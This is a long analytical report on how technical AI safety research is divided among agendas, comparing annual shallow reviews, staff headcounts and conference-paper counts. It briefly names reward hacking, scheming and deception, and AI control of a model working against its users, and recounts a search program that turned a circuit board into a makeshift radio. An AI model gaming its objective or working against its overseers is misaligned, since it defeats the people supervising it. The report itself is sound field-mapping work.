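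Arb Research says that the 2025 categories are specific to that year. The three editions are good evidence that a particular line of work was active at a particular time. But someone would have to sort the older material again under the newer categories before the editions could reliably show whether the field as a whole has become more or less diverse.

### Agendas that were renamed, merged or buried

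Comparing a single agenda across editions can easily mislead. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* renamed prosaic alignment "iterative alignment". The editors wanted a name that the people doing the work might accept, and noted that Paul Christiano had originally written about aligning "prosaic AGI", not about a prosaic kind of alignment. In 2025 they split the agenda in two, according to whether researchers intervene during a model's main training or afterwards, which added two new names and one extra agenda but no new idea. The estimated staff went from about 1,000 to more than 500 over the same period, almost certainly because the guess changed and not because many researchers left.

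Provable safety had two entries in 2023, one in 2024 and two again in 2025, under a heading that changed every year. In the first 2023 entry, the open agency architecture, an AI would build a detailed simulation of the world that people could understand, then make plans that had passed a formal check against human preferences. In the second, provably safe systems, an AI would have to prove that each action it recommended stayed within set limits. Leech wrote that he hoped the two would merge. The 2024 edition combined them but warned that the teams differ in important ways, and it mentioned a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as related work. In 2025 Bengio's proposal had its own entry, "Scientist AI", for a powerful system that models the world without pursuing goals.

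Oversight of written reasoning seemed to stop in 2024 and resume in 2025. It was a summer project in Larsen and Lifland's table and an Anthropic agenda in 2023. In 2024 it was on a list of agendas with no public output that year, although a separate entry covered one person's proposal for keeping a model's written reasoning honest. In 2025 "chain of thought monitoring", which uses the reasoning a model writes before it answers, had 17 outputs and the backing of three large companies. Matching the editions by name would show one agenda ending and another starting, while matching them by idea would show a single line of work that had a quiet year and then grew quickly.

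The reviews keep a "graveyard" for agendas known to be inactive, but it is often hard to tell whether an agenda has ended. The 2024 graveyard included agent foundations at MIRI, but noted that some of the researchers were continuing elsewhere. The same edition listed Dovetail, Alex Altair's agent foundations group, as active, and the 2025 edition has an entry for agent foundations itself. The 2024 graveyard also included "the name" of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had aimed to build an automated alignment researcher. A reader objected that OpenAI had dissolved the team and not just the name. One of the editors replied that others were still pursuing the agenda, and the reader agreed.

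Some agendas are left out of an annual review by accident. Steven Byrnes studies the brain circuits behind human social instincts, hoping to give AI systems something similar. His agenda was in the 2023 edition but missing from the first version of the 2024 edition, and the editors restored it after he commented on the post. In 2025 his work appears under a different name and heading. If he had not commented, his agenda would look as if it had stopped for a year.

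Measured turnover also depends on how broad the categories are. In a footnote to his remark about complete turnover, Leech made an exception for very broad categories such as "ontology identification", the study of how an AI system represents the world. He also expected a couple of the 2023 agendas to survive until 2028.

### Work that leaves no public trace

All these lists depend on public information. Arb Research concentrates on papers and blog posts and mostly ignores private documents, chat servers and code repositories. It tries to include early work that is hard to explain, but says it mostly fails and captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone could already write a paper about. The editors acknowledged in 2024 that counting by agenda has this bias too, since exploratory research without a manifesto does not look like an agenda. In 2025 they knew of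 three organisations, including Conjecture, that were active but had published no technical safety work that year. A note at the end lists these separately from the 74.

Missing work can make an estimate of diversity too high or too low. For example, a list of ten agendas with ten researchers each gives an effective number of agendas of 10. If the list has missed 50 people who all work on one of those agendas, the true figure is 5. If each of the 50 works alone on a separate new agenda, it is about 21.

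Both kinds of omission probably occur. Large companies keep private much of their routine work on training models to behave well, which belongs to the largest agenda on the list. Leaving it out makes the field look more balanced than it is. Independent researchers with half-formed ideas are also missing, which makes the field look less varied. The two errors don't necessarily cancel, because the first mainly affects measures that give weight to big agendas and the second mainly affects the plain count.

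Counting publications makes the first error worse. In the 2025 edition, the entries for iterative alignment during and after pretraining list 18 outputs in total, while the sparse coding entry lists 44. Sparse coding therefore looks more than twice as large as iterative alignment by publications, although its estimated staff of 50 to 100 is at most a fifth of iterative alignment's.

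## How has the mix of safety research changed since the 2010s?

The shallow reviews began in 2023, too late to record how safety research moved from its early mathematical programmes to today's work on language models. However, several early researchers wrote down what they planned to study and why, and bibliometric studies have counted and sorted publications from as far back as 1985. These studies use different databases and different definitions of safety, so their counts can't be combined into one series.

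### Three programmes from 2014 to 2016

In *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI announced a plan for theoretical work, with six supporting papers. The plan, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), has six topics. Four concern reliable reasoning: how a system can learn about a world it is part of, how an ideal agent would make decisions, how to reason about logical questions without the time or computing power to work out every answer, and how to reason about an agent more intelligent than oneself. The other two are how to build systems that tolerate their programmers' mistakes and how to get systems to learn what people value.

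A typical problem involves a machine whose only goal is to increase the amount of diamond in the world. Its programmers define diamond by the arrangement of its atoms, but the machine may come to represent the world in terms of quantum physics, with nothing in its model that neatly corresponds to an atom. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a general method for identifying diamond in such a model. Researchers can work on this with pen and paper, and an answer would be useful for almost any sufficiently advanced machine.

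Soares and Fallenstein thought that even extensive testing could not justify trusting a system much cleverer than its designers. They cited an experiment in which a search program had to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The program turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. This solution would not have worked in a simplified simulation of the board.

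Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model of a better foundation. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player that follows every possible line of moves to its end and then works backwards. No computer can complete that search, but the description makes clear what practical chess programs are approximating. The two researchers wanted a similar description of intelligence in general before anyone built generally intelligent machines.

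They also looked for topics that few other people were studying. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, mainly because it already had an active community. The agenda was therefore deliberately very different from most other research when it began.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three others, started from machine learning instead. It describes five ways a learning system can go wrong. The system may cause unwanted side effects, exploit flaws in how its success is scored (reward hacking), misbehave when frequent supervision is impractical, take dangerous actions while exploring, or fail in conditions unlike those of its training. Researchers could study all five in small experiments with the methods available at the time.

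In November 2016 Christiano argued that prosaic alignment should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He put the chance that people would build "prosaic" AI at more than 10%. His argument did not depend on a higher figure, because researchers could start at once and advanced AI was more likely to be prosaic if it came soon. He guessed that alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as if it took longer.

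Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought aligning such systems was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution. He also argued that strong evidence of impossibility would be valuable, because it would show that the world had to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe.

### MIRI's change of course

MIRI began working on machine learning that same year. In July 2016 it announced a second agenda, on value alignment for advanced machine-learning systems, and gave the original agenda its present title to distinguish the two. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that it had focused on agent foundations from 2013 and had shifted its main effort to "engineering-heavy" research directions in 2017–2020. After several more years of reconsidering its options, it made policy and communications its top focus.

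MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute had become more pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. MIRI said it was still supporting various technical research programmes. But that August, Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the institute had eliminated its agent foundations team and that he had been out of a job for just over a month. Later that year, a member of MIRI's communications team described the remaining alignment research as "much less than before".

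MIRI's history is good evidence that the best-known agent foundations team closed, but weaker evidence about why the wider field changed. The institute had moved its main effort to engineering seven years before it cut the team. Its stated reason for leaving technical work was a shortage of time, which would also apply to other slow research programmes. Some of the agent foundations researchers continued their work elsewhere.

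### The published record up to 2023

In academic databases, by contrast, machine learning is prominent throughout the 2010s. For *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases for work published between 1985 and 2019. They wrote queries for 11 topics, including interpretability, value alignment, reward hacking and adversarial robustness, which is resistance to inputs designed to fool a system. They adjusted the queries until about 90% of sampled results were relevant.

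They found that research had increased significantly since 2015 and that interpretability, in which they included "explainable AI", contributed most to the growth. Value alignment was a small topic but had suddenly started to grow. Reward hacking and ways to interrupt a running system received little attention.

This literature extends well beyond the community that MIRI belonged to. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249. Decision trees were a keyword in 1,017 papers and fuzzy systems in 929, and both topics are much older than modern language models. None of the 11 queries was for agent foundations, so the study could not have shown whether that field grew or shrank. Juric and colleagues warn that a considerable amount of interesting work appears only in preprints, blogs and blog comments, and that MIRI had decided not to publish most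 of its research.

Citations can help find research that keyword searches miss. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map of science that groups papers by how they cite one another, built by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They looked for groups on robustness, interpretability or reward learning, in which a system learns its objective instead of being given it. They found 42 groups using keywords, then read titles and then abstracts, and kept eight groups with 15,197 papers in total.

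The robustness groups hold 6,154 papers, the interpretability groups 5,004 and the reward learning groups 4,039. Not every paper is about safety, but Toner and Acharya estimate that 79% to 96% of each robustness or interpretability group is relevant. The robustness groups contained almost no papers before 2014 and began growing quickly around 2017. Most of this research was about adversarial examples, such as a photograph of a school bus that an image classifier mistakes for an ostrich because of changes too small for a person to notice. The search again did not cover agent foundations.

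For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases in November 2023 for work on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They then followed citations from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. This gave them 2,783 papers. They read in full those that passed a first screening, and sorted the 383 they selected by the risk each one addressed.

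Noisy or unusual data was the largest of the eight categories, followed by a lack of monitoring, which includes interpretability, and then systems with the wrong specification. The smallest was undesirable behaviour, which includes questions from agent foundations, such as whether an agent would accept correction or what happens if it can modify its own code. About 10% of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without testing the algorithms.

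Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than its association with human extinction suggests. Their search somewhat favoured that result, because "robust" is a common word in ordinary machine learning. They excluded online forums, which they acknowledge are central to some safety communities.

*Researching Alignment Research* (2022) covers forum posts as well as arXiv papers, and uses software to group them into five clusters. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum and applied work mostly on arXiv, which suggests that someone who read only the papers would describe the field differently from someone who read only the forum. The cluster sizes are hard to interpret because they add up to 3,201 texts, while the collection lists only 2,845.

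The common account that safety research moved from mathematical theory to machine learning therefore fits the community around MIRI and the Alignment Forum much better than academic research. In the late 2010s, academics were publishing thousands of papers on robustness and interpretability, many of which continued existing machine learning research. Part of the change since then is that the two groups now study the same systems.

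### Ten conferences from 2020 to 2025

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) give the most detailed yearly figures. To study how safety research treats racial harm, particularly harm to Black communities, they identified the safety papers at ten leading conferences and sorted them by topic. They analysed 69,290 papers from the main programmes between 2020 and 2025, about 76% from four machine-learning conferences, 21% from three language-processing conferences, and the rest from three conferences on ethics and society.

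A language model from DeepSeek sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro define safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They chose this narrow definition because AI companies use a similar one in their safety policies.

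The first pass was deliberately broad and kept 3,172 possible safety papers. In a second pass, a related model classified safety as a main goal, an equal goal or a side note in each paper. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers in which safety was a side note, which left 2,182. Each of these was assigned one main topic from a list of 19, arranged in seven groups.

| Group | Topics, with number of papers | Papers | Share |
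|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | Interpretability (761), monitoring (18) | 779 | 35.7% |
| Robustness, defence and systemic control | Red-teaming (422), adversarial robustness (127) | 549 | 25.2% |
| Capability control and unlearning | Alignment training (398) | 398 | 18.2% |
| Threat modelling, elicitation and evaluations | Safeguards (124), evaluations of harm and trustworthiness (91), six smaller topics (44) | 259 | 11.9% |
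| Scalable oversight and value learning | Scalable oversight (113), multi-agent safety (19) | 132 | 6.0% |
| Agent foundations and alignment theory | Agent foundations (37) | 37 | 1.7% |
| Technical governance and policy | Policy and governance (21), strategy and forecasting (6), AI welfare (1) | 28 | 1.3% |

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The third group's name is misleading because all 398 of its papers are about alignment training, which is closely related to what is called iterative alignment in the shallow reviews.

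The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Papers from 2024 and 2025 make up 85% of all the safety papers counted, so the table mainly describes the field in those two years.

### How reliable is the sorting?

Silva and Oduro repeated both passes on samples using a different language model, Google's Gemma 4. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed 85% of the time on whether the topic was central enough to count, but kappa was only 0.46. Most papers pass this second test, so judges would often agree on it by chance, which lowers kappa. A measure less sensitive to this problem gave 0.79.

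One of the researchers then reviewed 131 disagreements between the models and sided with the original labels in 96 of them. On the first pass, the reviewer sided with the original labels in only 12 of 30 disagreements. In the other 18, the original labels kept papers that the reviewer would have dropped. The second pass exists partly to remove such papers.

The reviewer did not check the topic labels, which matter most for tracking how the mix changed. The evidence for their accuracy is that the two models chose the same group for 85% of papers, with a kappa of 0.83. That agreement is high, but both models can make the same mistake, and a group with only a few papers in a given year could easily gain or lose several through mislabeling.

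The definitions have a larger effect than such errors. Roytburg and Miller had sorted papers from many of the same conferences using a broader definition of safety. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller counted as safety in their own collection. Their model had classified only 27% of these as safety, with 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning, and most of the rest under ethics.

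One rule directly affects the trend in topics by counting attacks on image classifiers as reliability research and attacks on language models as safety research. Most of the work on adversarial examples that Toner and Acharya describe would therefore not count as safety research, although it was one of the largest bodies of safety-related research in the late 2010s. Interpretability work, by contrast, counts as safety research even on a toy model if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason. These rules are defensible for a study of highly capable systems, but they lower the count of robustness research in the early years and so make it look newer than it is.

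### From shares back to papers

Within the safety class, interpretability and understanding fell from 55.9% of papers to 32.5% in five years, and agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Robustness and defence, capability control, and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. Silva and Oduro describe this as a move from understanding models to attacking and constraining them, driven by the spread of chatbots.

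Multiplying each share by the year's total gives the approximate number of papers behind it.

| | 2020 share | 2020 papers | 2025 share | 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 19 | 32.5% | about 417 |
| Robustness and defence, capability control, threat modelling | 18% | 6 | 60% | about 770 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 6 | 0.6% | about 8 |
| Oversight and governance | 9% | 3 | 7% | about 90 |
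| All safety papers | 100% | 34 | 100% | 1,282 |

Agent foundations lost almost its entire share of safety research at these conferences because the rest of the field became about 45 times larger between 2020 and 2025. Its own output rose slightly, from six papers to about eight. The subject has 37 papers in total, which leaves 23 for 2021 to 2024, or just under six a year.

The 2020 figures are also fragile, as Silva and Oduro point out for any year with fewer than 50 papers. With only 34 papers, one more or fewer would have changed a share by about three percentage points. By their margin-of-error formula, six papers out of 34 is compatible with an underlying share of 8% to 34%. Even 8% is far above 0.6%, so the fall is real, but 17.6% is much too precise an estimate of the starting share.

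The conferences as a whole accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, nearly three times as many. Agent foundations would have needed about 17 papers in 2025 to keep its share of all accepted papers, and it had about eight. Its share of all accepted papers therefore fell by roughly half, while its share of safety papers fell by 96%. The drop among safety papers is much larger because it reflects the many new papers on other safety topics as well as the lack of growth in agent foundations.

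The shares don't show whether any researchers changed agenda. Everyone who wrote the six papers from 2020 could have continued the same work, and the share would still have fallen sharply. Newcomers who went straight into work on language models would be enough to explain most of the shift. Tracking individual authors from year to year would settle the question, but these totals don't include that information.

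The change did not make the mix less even. By the concentration index, the 34 papers from 2020 are equivalent to fewer than three equally sized groups, because more than half were about interpretability. The 2,182 papers from all six years, most of them recent, are equivalent to 4.1 groups. But a measure that included how different the topics are from each other would give more weight to what the field lost, because the mathematics of ideal agents has much less in common with red-teaming than alignment training does.

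### What conferences leave out

Conference papers underrepresent agent foundations research. Theory makes up 9 of the 74 agendas in the 2025 shallow review, or about 12%, but well under 1% of that year's conference papers on safety. Nearly 94% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's collection rely on automated metrics, such as scores on a standard test, which can't evaluate an argument about what it means for an agent to have goals. Much agent foundations work appears on the Alignment Forum, where researchers can post unfinished ideas and discuss them in the comments, and some of it never becomes a formal paper.

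Counting forum posts would raise the share of agent foundations in every year, but it would not necessarily make the decline look smaller. If researchers had written 100 substantial posts on the subject in 2020 and another 100 in 2025, and nobody had posted about anything else, adding the posts to the conference papers would give a share of 79% in 2020 and 8% in 2025. That is a larger fall in percentage points than the papers alone show, because the posts raise the share much more in 2020, when there were only 34 papers. To keep the share steady, the total amount of work on agent foundations would have had to grow as fast as the number of conference papers on safety, which rose nearly 38-fold in five years.

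Other parts of the field also rarely appear at conferences. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers, 1.3% of the safety papers, on scheming and deception, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, biological risk, and control combined. Two of them were on control, which here means keeping a model safe to use even if it is working against its users, even though Leech guessed that about ten people were working on it at one organisation, Redwood Research, in 2023.

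Some of the gap for evaluations comes from the choice of venues. Silva and Oduro excluded workshops, journals, preprints, company reports and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. A new test for language models would fit naturally in a benchmark track, and a company that tests its own model before release may publish the results itself. This makes the growth of evaluations, one of the most visible changes in the annual reviews, much harder to see in this conference record.

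### Is interpretability shrinking?

The number of papers on interpretability and understanding grew from 19 to about 417, and their share of all papers at the ten conferences rose from about 0.3% to 2.1%. Interpretability's share of safety papers fell by more than 23 percentage points in Silva and Oduro's data, but this doesn't mean researchers are losing interest in it. The share fell only because the groups concerned with attacks, training and safeguards grew faster, from six papers to about 770. Those groups accounted for about 61% of the 1,248-paper increase in the yearly total of safety papers, and interpretability accounted for 32%.

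The starting point of 55.9% was also unusual. It is based on 34 papers from one year, selected under rules that included interpretability research on small models but excluded most research on fooling image classifiers. In Toner and Acharya's broader collection, interpretability was already a smaller category than robustness.

Interpretability covers different things in different studies. Juric and colleagues, who found that it was the main source of growth up to 2019, included methods for explaining a system's decisions to people. Toner and Acharya included a group of nearly 1,500 papers on extracting decision rules from neural networks. Silva and Oduro put after-the-fact explanations under reliability, and explanations for people affected by a decision under ethics. Mechanistic interpretability is only part of what the earlier studies counted.

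Headcounts from the same period also suggest that mechanistic interpretability was a large and active agenda. Leech estimated in 2023 that about 80 full-time equivalents were working on its most ambitious form, which aims to reconstruct everything a model has learned, circuit by circuit. He put a question mark next to the number and wrote, with low confidence, that the subject "probably has its share of people by now".

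## Do a few agendas hold most of the researchers and papers?

A list of agendas gives about the same space to a project with three people as to one with 500, so measuring how unequal the agendas are requires counting people or papers. Stephen McAleese counted people in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post that updates his 2022 estimate. His estimate for technical AI safety rose from about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, and the curve he fitted to the data rises by 21% a year. He counted roughly 500 more people in policy, governance and advocacy, but the figures below leave them out.

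McAleese's dataset covers organisations rather than agendas. For each organisation, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made an "intuitive guess" at the number of people working on technical safety. He also gave each organisation a single category, such as interpretability or evaluations. The organisations still active in 2025 add up to 604 FTEs in 17 categories.

| Category | Active organisations | FTEs | Share |
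|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 | 17% |
| Language-model safety | 14 | 82 | 14% |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 3 | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 5 | 21 | 3% |
| Control | 2 | 11 | 2% |
| Multi-agent alignment | 2 | 11 | 2% |
| Interdisciplinary | 2 | 10 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 1% |
| Seven smaller categories | 7 | 20 | 3% |

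Four of the 17 categories account for 82% of the staff. This is as concentrated as an even split among 5.3 categories by the concentration index, or 7.1 by the entropy measure. Agent foundations has eight people: five at Dovetail, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. It would have 18 if MIRI, which McAleese lists at ten people, had kept its team.

The largest category, "miscellaneous", has 190 people and covers several lines of research. McAleese describes it as mostly empirical work that doesn't focus purely on language models, such as scalable oversight and adversarial robustness, together with organisations that cover too many subjects to fit elsewhere. It includes Google DeepMind's safety teams, a Stanford centre, and MATS, which trains new researchers in many different agendas. Counting the category as one agenda gives an effective number of 5.3. The effective number would be 10.9 if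 all 190 people worked on separate projects, 9.9 if each of the 15 organisations counted as its own agenda, and 5.1 if the category were left out. Since the 190 people clearly don't share one agenda, 5.3 is probably too low.

### How far to trust the headcount

Readers of the post soon found errors. The first version listed Apart Research, which runs short research sprints, in two rows, one with 10 people and one with 40. McAleese replaced them with a single row of 30. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* had estimated Apart's staff at 1 to 10. Estimates for Google DeepMind also differ. Leech guessed in 2023 that its alignment team had about 40 people, McAleese's figure for 2025 is 30, and a reader thought the true number was over 40.

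Giving each organisation only one category causes a different kind of error. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, but Arb Research lists 13 safety teams there, including ones for control, alignment evaluations and Claude's character. All 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute count under evaluations, although Arb Research also lists the institute under control, debate and mathematical guarantees.

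These errors affect the size of particular categories much more than the overall concentration. Moving Anthropic's 40 people to language-model safety would swap the sizes of the two categories, leaving 82 people in interpretability and 122 in language-model safety, so the effective number would stay at 5.3. Dividing the 40 equally among interpretability, language-model safety, evaluations and control would raise it only to 5.4. McAleese's table is therefore a poor guide to how many people work on interpretability, but a better one to how unevenly the field divides among broad subjects.

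The people missing from the count are a more serious problem. An academic who works on technical safety objected that McAleese had counted only the staff of organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Many other people do safety research without using that label. Some employees of safety organisations do other work, which inflates the count, but the academic expected the undercount to be larger. McAleese agreed. He said his count would entirely miss, for example, a language-model researcher who divides their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods.

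Another reader tried to estimate the size of the undercount from McAleese's revisions. In 2022 his figure for 2016 was below 50 technical researchers, and by 2025 it was above 100. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, the 2025 total may be 50% to 100% too low. McAleese replied that he had added organisations to the dataset but had also changed an assumption. In his earlier model, each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, while the new model uses its present staff count for every year since its founding. The dataset therefore lists 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. This assumption means the dataset can't show how concentration has changed over time.

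The effect on concentration depends on what the missing people work on. Suppose the field is 50% larger than McAleese's total, which would add 302 people. If they divide among the categories as the people he counted do, the effective number stays at 5.3. It falls to 3.9 if they all work on language-model safety and rises to 11.8 if each has a separate project. Silva and Oduro's conference papers suggest that many of the missing academics do work on language models, since red-teaming and alignment training were two of the three largest topics.

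### Staff estimates for each agenda

The shallow reviews avoid the single-category rule by estimating staff for each agenda. Their compilers guessed from public information, and many entries in the 2023 edition have a question mark instead of a number. The table compares some of the agendas that are recognizable from one edition to the next.

| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | about 1,000 | 1,000+ | 500+ |
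| Reverse engineering of models | 80? | 100+ | 100–200 |
| Capability evaluations | about 63 | 100+ | 100+ |
| Red-teaming | ? | 10–50 | 100+ |
| Sparse coding | no separate entry | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | no separate entry | 10–50 | 2–20 |
| Control | 10? | 9 | 5–50 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1 | 1 | 1–5 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Weak-to-strong generalisation uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Brain-like AGI safety is Steven Byrnes's work on human social instincts. The learning-theoretic agenda, led by Vanessa Kosoy, aims for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, both people and machines, that defines what it means for two agents to be aligned.

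In all three editions, the largest agenda is hundreds of times the size of the smallest. Red-teaming and sparse coding appear to have grown quickly between 2024 and 2025, since the lowest 2025 estimate for each is at least as high as its highest 2024 estimate. The figures for control are harder to interpret because the 2023 and 2024 estimates cover essentially one organisation, Redwood Research, while the 2025 entry also lists the AI Security Institute and three large companies. The 2025 range is also wide, and its 5 to 50 staff could mean that the number halved or grew fivefold.

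Arb Research gives an estimate of full-time equivalents (FTEs) for most of the 74 agendas in the 2025 edition. The lower ends of the ranges add up to about 1,640 FTEs, and the upper ends to about 3,370 if open-ended estimates such as "500+" are counted at their minimum. The effective number of agendas is 8.7 with the lower ends and 24 with the upper ends. The second number is higher mainly because the estimates for other agendas increase while the one for iterative alignment stays at 500.

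Uncertainty about iterative alignment affects the result about as much as uncertainty about all the other agendas combined. With every other agenda at the low end of its range, raising iterative alignment to the 1,000 people estimated in 2024 cuts the effective number of agendas from 8.7 to 4.3. Leaving it out, on the grounds that it describes people's jobs rather than a research programme, raises the number to 22.

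Whether to count the companies' post-training teams as safety researchers also matters for the monoculture debate. If they are included, close to a third of the field does one kind of work, by the lower estimates. Without them, the field consists of many small and medium-sized groups, and the four largest agendas (reverse engineering, safeguards, capability evaluations and red-teaming) each have around 9% of the staff.

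### Why the two headcounts don't match

The lower ends of Arb Research's ranges add up to almost three times McAleese's 604. Without iterative alignment, the total is about 1,140, still nearly twice McAleese's figure.

Some of the gap comes from counting the same people more than once. Arb Research names Jacob Steinhardt under iterative alignment, in-context learning, the extraction of hidden knowledge from models, AI explanations of AIs, and training models to explain themselves. If the estimates for these five agendas each count him as a full-time researcher, their sum counts him five times. FTE figures should divide his time among the agendas, but the ranges are too rough to show whether they do. McAleese counts each organisation's staff only once, and puts Steinhardt's nine-person research group under "miscellaneous".

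The two sources also differ on who counts as doing safety work. McAleese counted people who work full time on advancing technical safety or interpretability, and has 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta. Arb Research's figure of 500 or more covers post-training staff, and it says the figure is right only "in some sense". Even a single company's safety staff can be hard to define. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists 80 people in OpenAI's safety systems group, but notes that many of them worked on preventing offensive language and copyright violations.

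Journalists who use a narrow definition also get small numbers. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated safety staffing at AI companies and concluded that all the safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people at most. McAleese's figures for Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta add up to 90. Both numbers are consistent with more than 500 people doing post-training, as long as most of them aren't counted as safety staff.

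The categories don't correspond either. McAleese lists Transluce, a non-profit that builds AI tools for studying other AI systems, as an interpretability organisation with 15 people. Arb Research puts Transluce's work under "Make AI solve it" and estimates its staff at 15 to 30. The staff figures are roughly consistent, but only McAleese's interpretability total includes Transluce.

The two sources' counts are closest for very small agendas. CORAL, Kosoy's organisation, has two people in McAleese's table, and the learning-theoretic agenda has three in Arb Research's. Byrnes counts as one person in McAleese's table and as one to five in Arb Research's. Teams this small are easy to count when everyone knows their members by name. The counts differ most for the large companies' routine work on models, which has the greatest effect on any measure of concentration. The gap varies too much between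 agendas for a fixed conversion factor to reconcile the two sources.

### Counting papers instead

Counting papers avoids having to guess how many people are on a team. The 2025 shallow review has 772 listings under its 74 agendas, excluding 54 that it places under particular companies. A listing is one appearance of a paper or post under an agenda, so a paper listed under three agendas counts three times. The last column of the table gives the effective number of agendas within each heading, treating each heading as a separate field.

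| Heading | Agendas | Listings | Share of listings | Effective agendas within the heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | 25 | 222 | 28.8% | 17.8 |
| White-box safety | 14 | 202 | 26.2% | 8.9 |
| Evals | 12 | 183 | 23.7% | 6.1 |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8.4% | 8.1 |
| Multi-agent first | 6 | 62 | 8.0% | 5.8 |
| Make AI solve it | 5 | 25 | 3.2% | 4.3 |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | 1.7% | 2.6 |

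The five largest agendas together have a quarter of the listings: red-teaming (57), sparse coding (44), capability evaluations (34), reverse engineering (33) and control (22). It takes the 18 largest to reach half. The 25 agendas with five listings or fewer make up a third of all agendas but have only an eighth of the listings.

The effective number of agendas, out of 74 listed, is 42 by the concentration index and 56 by the entropy measure. Errors in the list hardly matter here, since removing the four repeated items under red-teaming and capability evaluations raises the effective number by less than one.

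Grouping the same 772 listings by the seven headings reduces the effective number from 42 to 4.5. Three headings (black-box safety, white-box safety and evals) have 79% of the listings. Both effective numbers are correct, so people can cite the same list as evidence that research gathers in a few clusters (4.5) or that dozens of programmes compete (42).

The numbers rule out the extreme versions of each claim. No single agenda dominates the published work, since even red-teaming has only 7% of the listings. Mechanistic interpretability, which critics most often cite as a fashion, has about 10% counting reverse engineering and sparse coding, or 26% counting everything under white-box safety. It is a large part of the field but well short of a majority. However, the count of 74 programmes includes many that barely publish. Safety by construction has 13 listings in total, fewer than a quarter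 as many as red-teaming alone.

Whether 42 or 4.5 is more informative depends on how different the agendas under one heading are. Treating sparse coding as no closer to reverse engineering than to game theory gives 42, and treating sparse coding and reverse engineering as the same thing gives 4.5. If agendas under different headings have nothing in common, the effective number is about 8 when those under the same heading are half alike, and about 23 when they are only 10% alike. Even 10% similarity removes almost half of the apparent diversity, because the three big headings contain so many pairs of related agendas.

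These calculations still treat the headings as completely different, although they overlap. Control is listed under black-box safety, for instance, but control researchers often test detectors that read a model's internal activity. Accounting for such links would lower all the estimates further.

The last column of the table also shows that listings are spread more evenly across agendas under the smaller headings. The nine theory agendas are equivalent to 8.1 equal ones, and the six multi-agent agendas to 5.8. The 12 evals agendas are equivalent to only 6.1, because red-teaming has almost a third of the listings. Theory has the higher figure despite having about a third as many listings as evals. One reason may be that a theorist can pursue a separate idea alone, while a successful method of attacking models is easy for others to copy and vary. Arb Research may also have split theory more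 finely, perhaps because theorists describe their projects as distinct programmes.

### Papers and people give different pictures

The field looks much less concentrated by papers than by staff, mainly because some agendas have far more papers per person than others. The effective number of agendas is 42 by paper listings and between 8.7 and 24 by Arb Research's staff estimates.

Iterative alignment has 18 listings for at least 500 staff, or one for every 28 people. Eight of the nine theory agendas have staff estimates, totaling between 14 and 73 people, who produced 55 listings. That is between 0.75 and almost four listings per person. A forum post of a few pages counts the same as a paper by a large team, and theorists write many such posts. The learning-theoretic agenda has six listings from three people.

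As a result, theory has 8.4% of the listings but at most a few per cent of the staff. This may explain part of the disagreement about monoculture, because people who read the Alignment Forum see a wide variety of ideas, including agent foundations and related subjects, while people who look at where researchers have jobs see most researchers working on a few kinds of research.

Counting papers shows which ideas someone is exploring, and an agenda with three people and six papers is still a real part of the field. The number of researchers comes closer to measuring where the field puts its effort.

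### What a headcount leaves out

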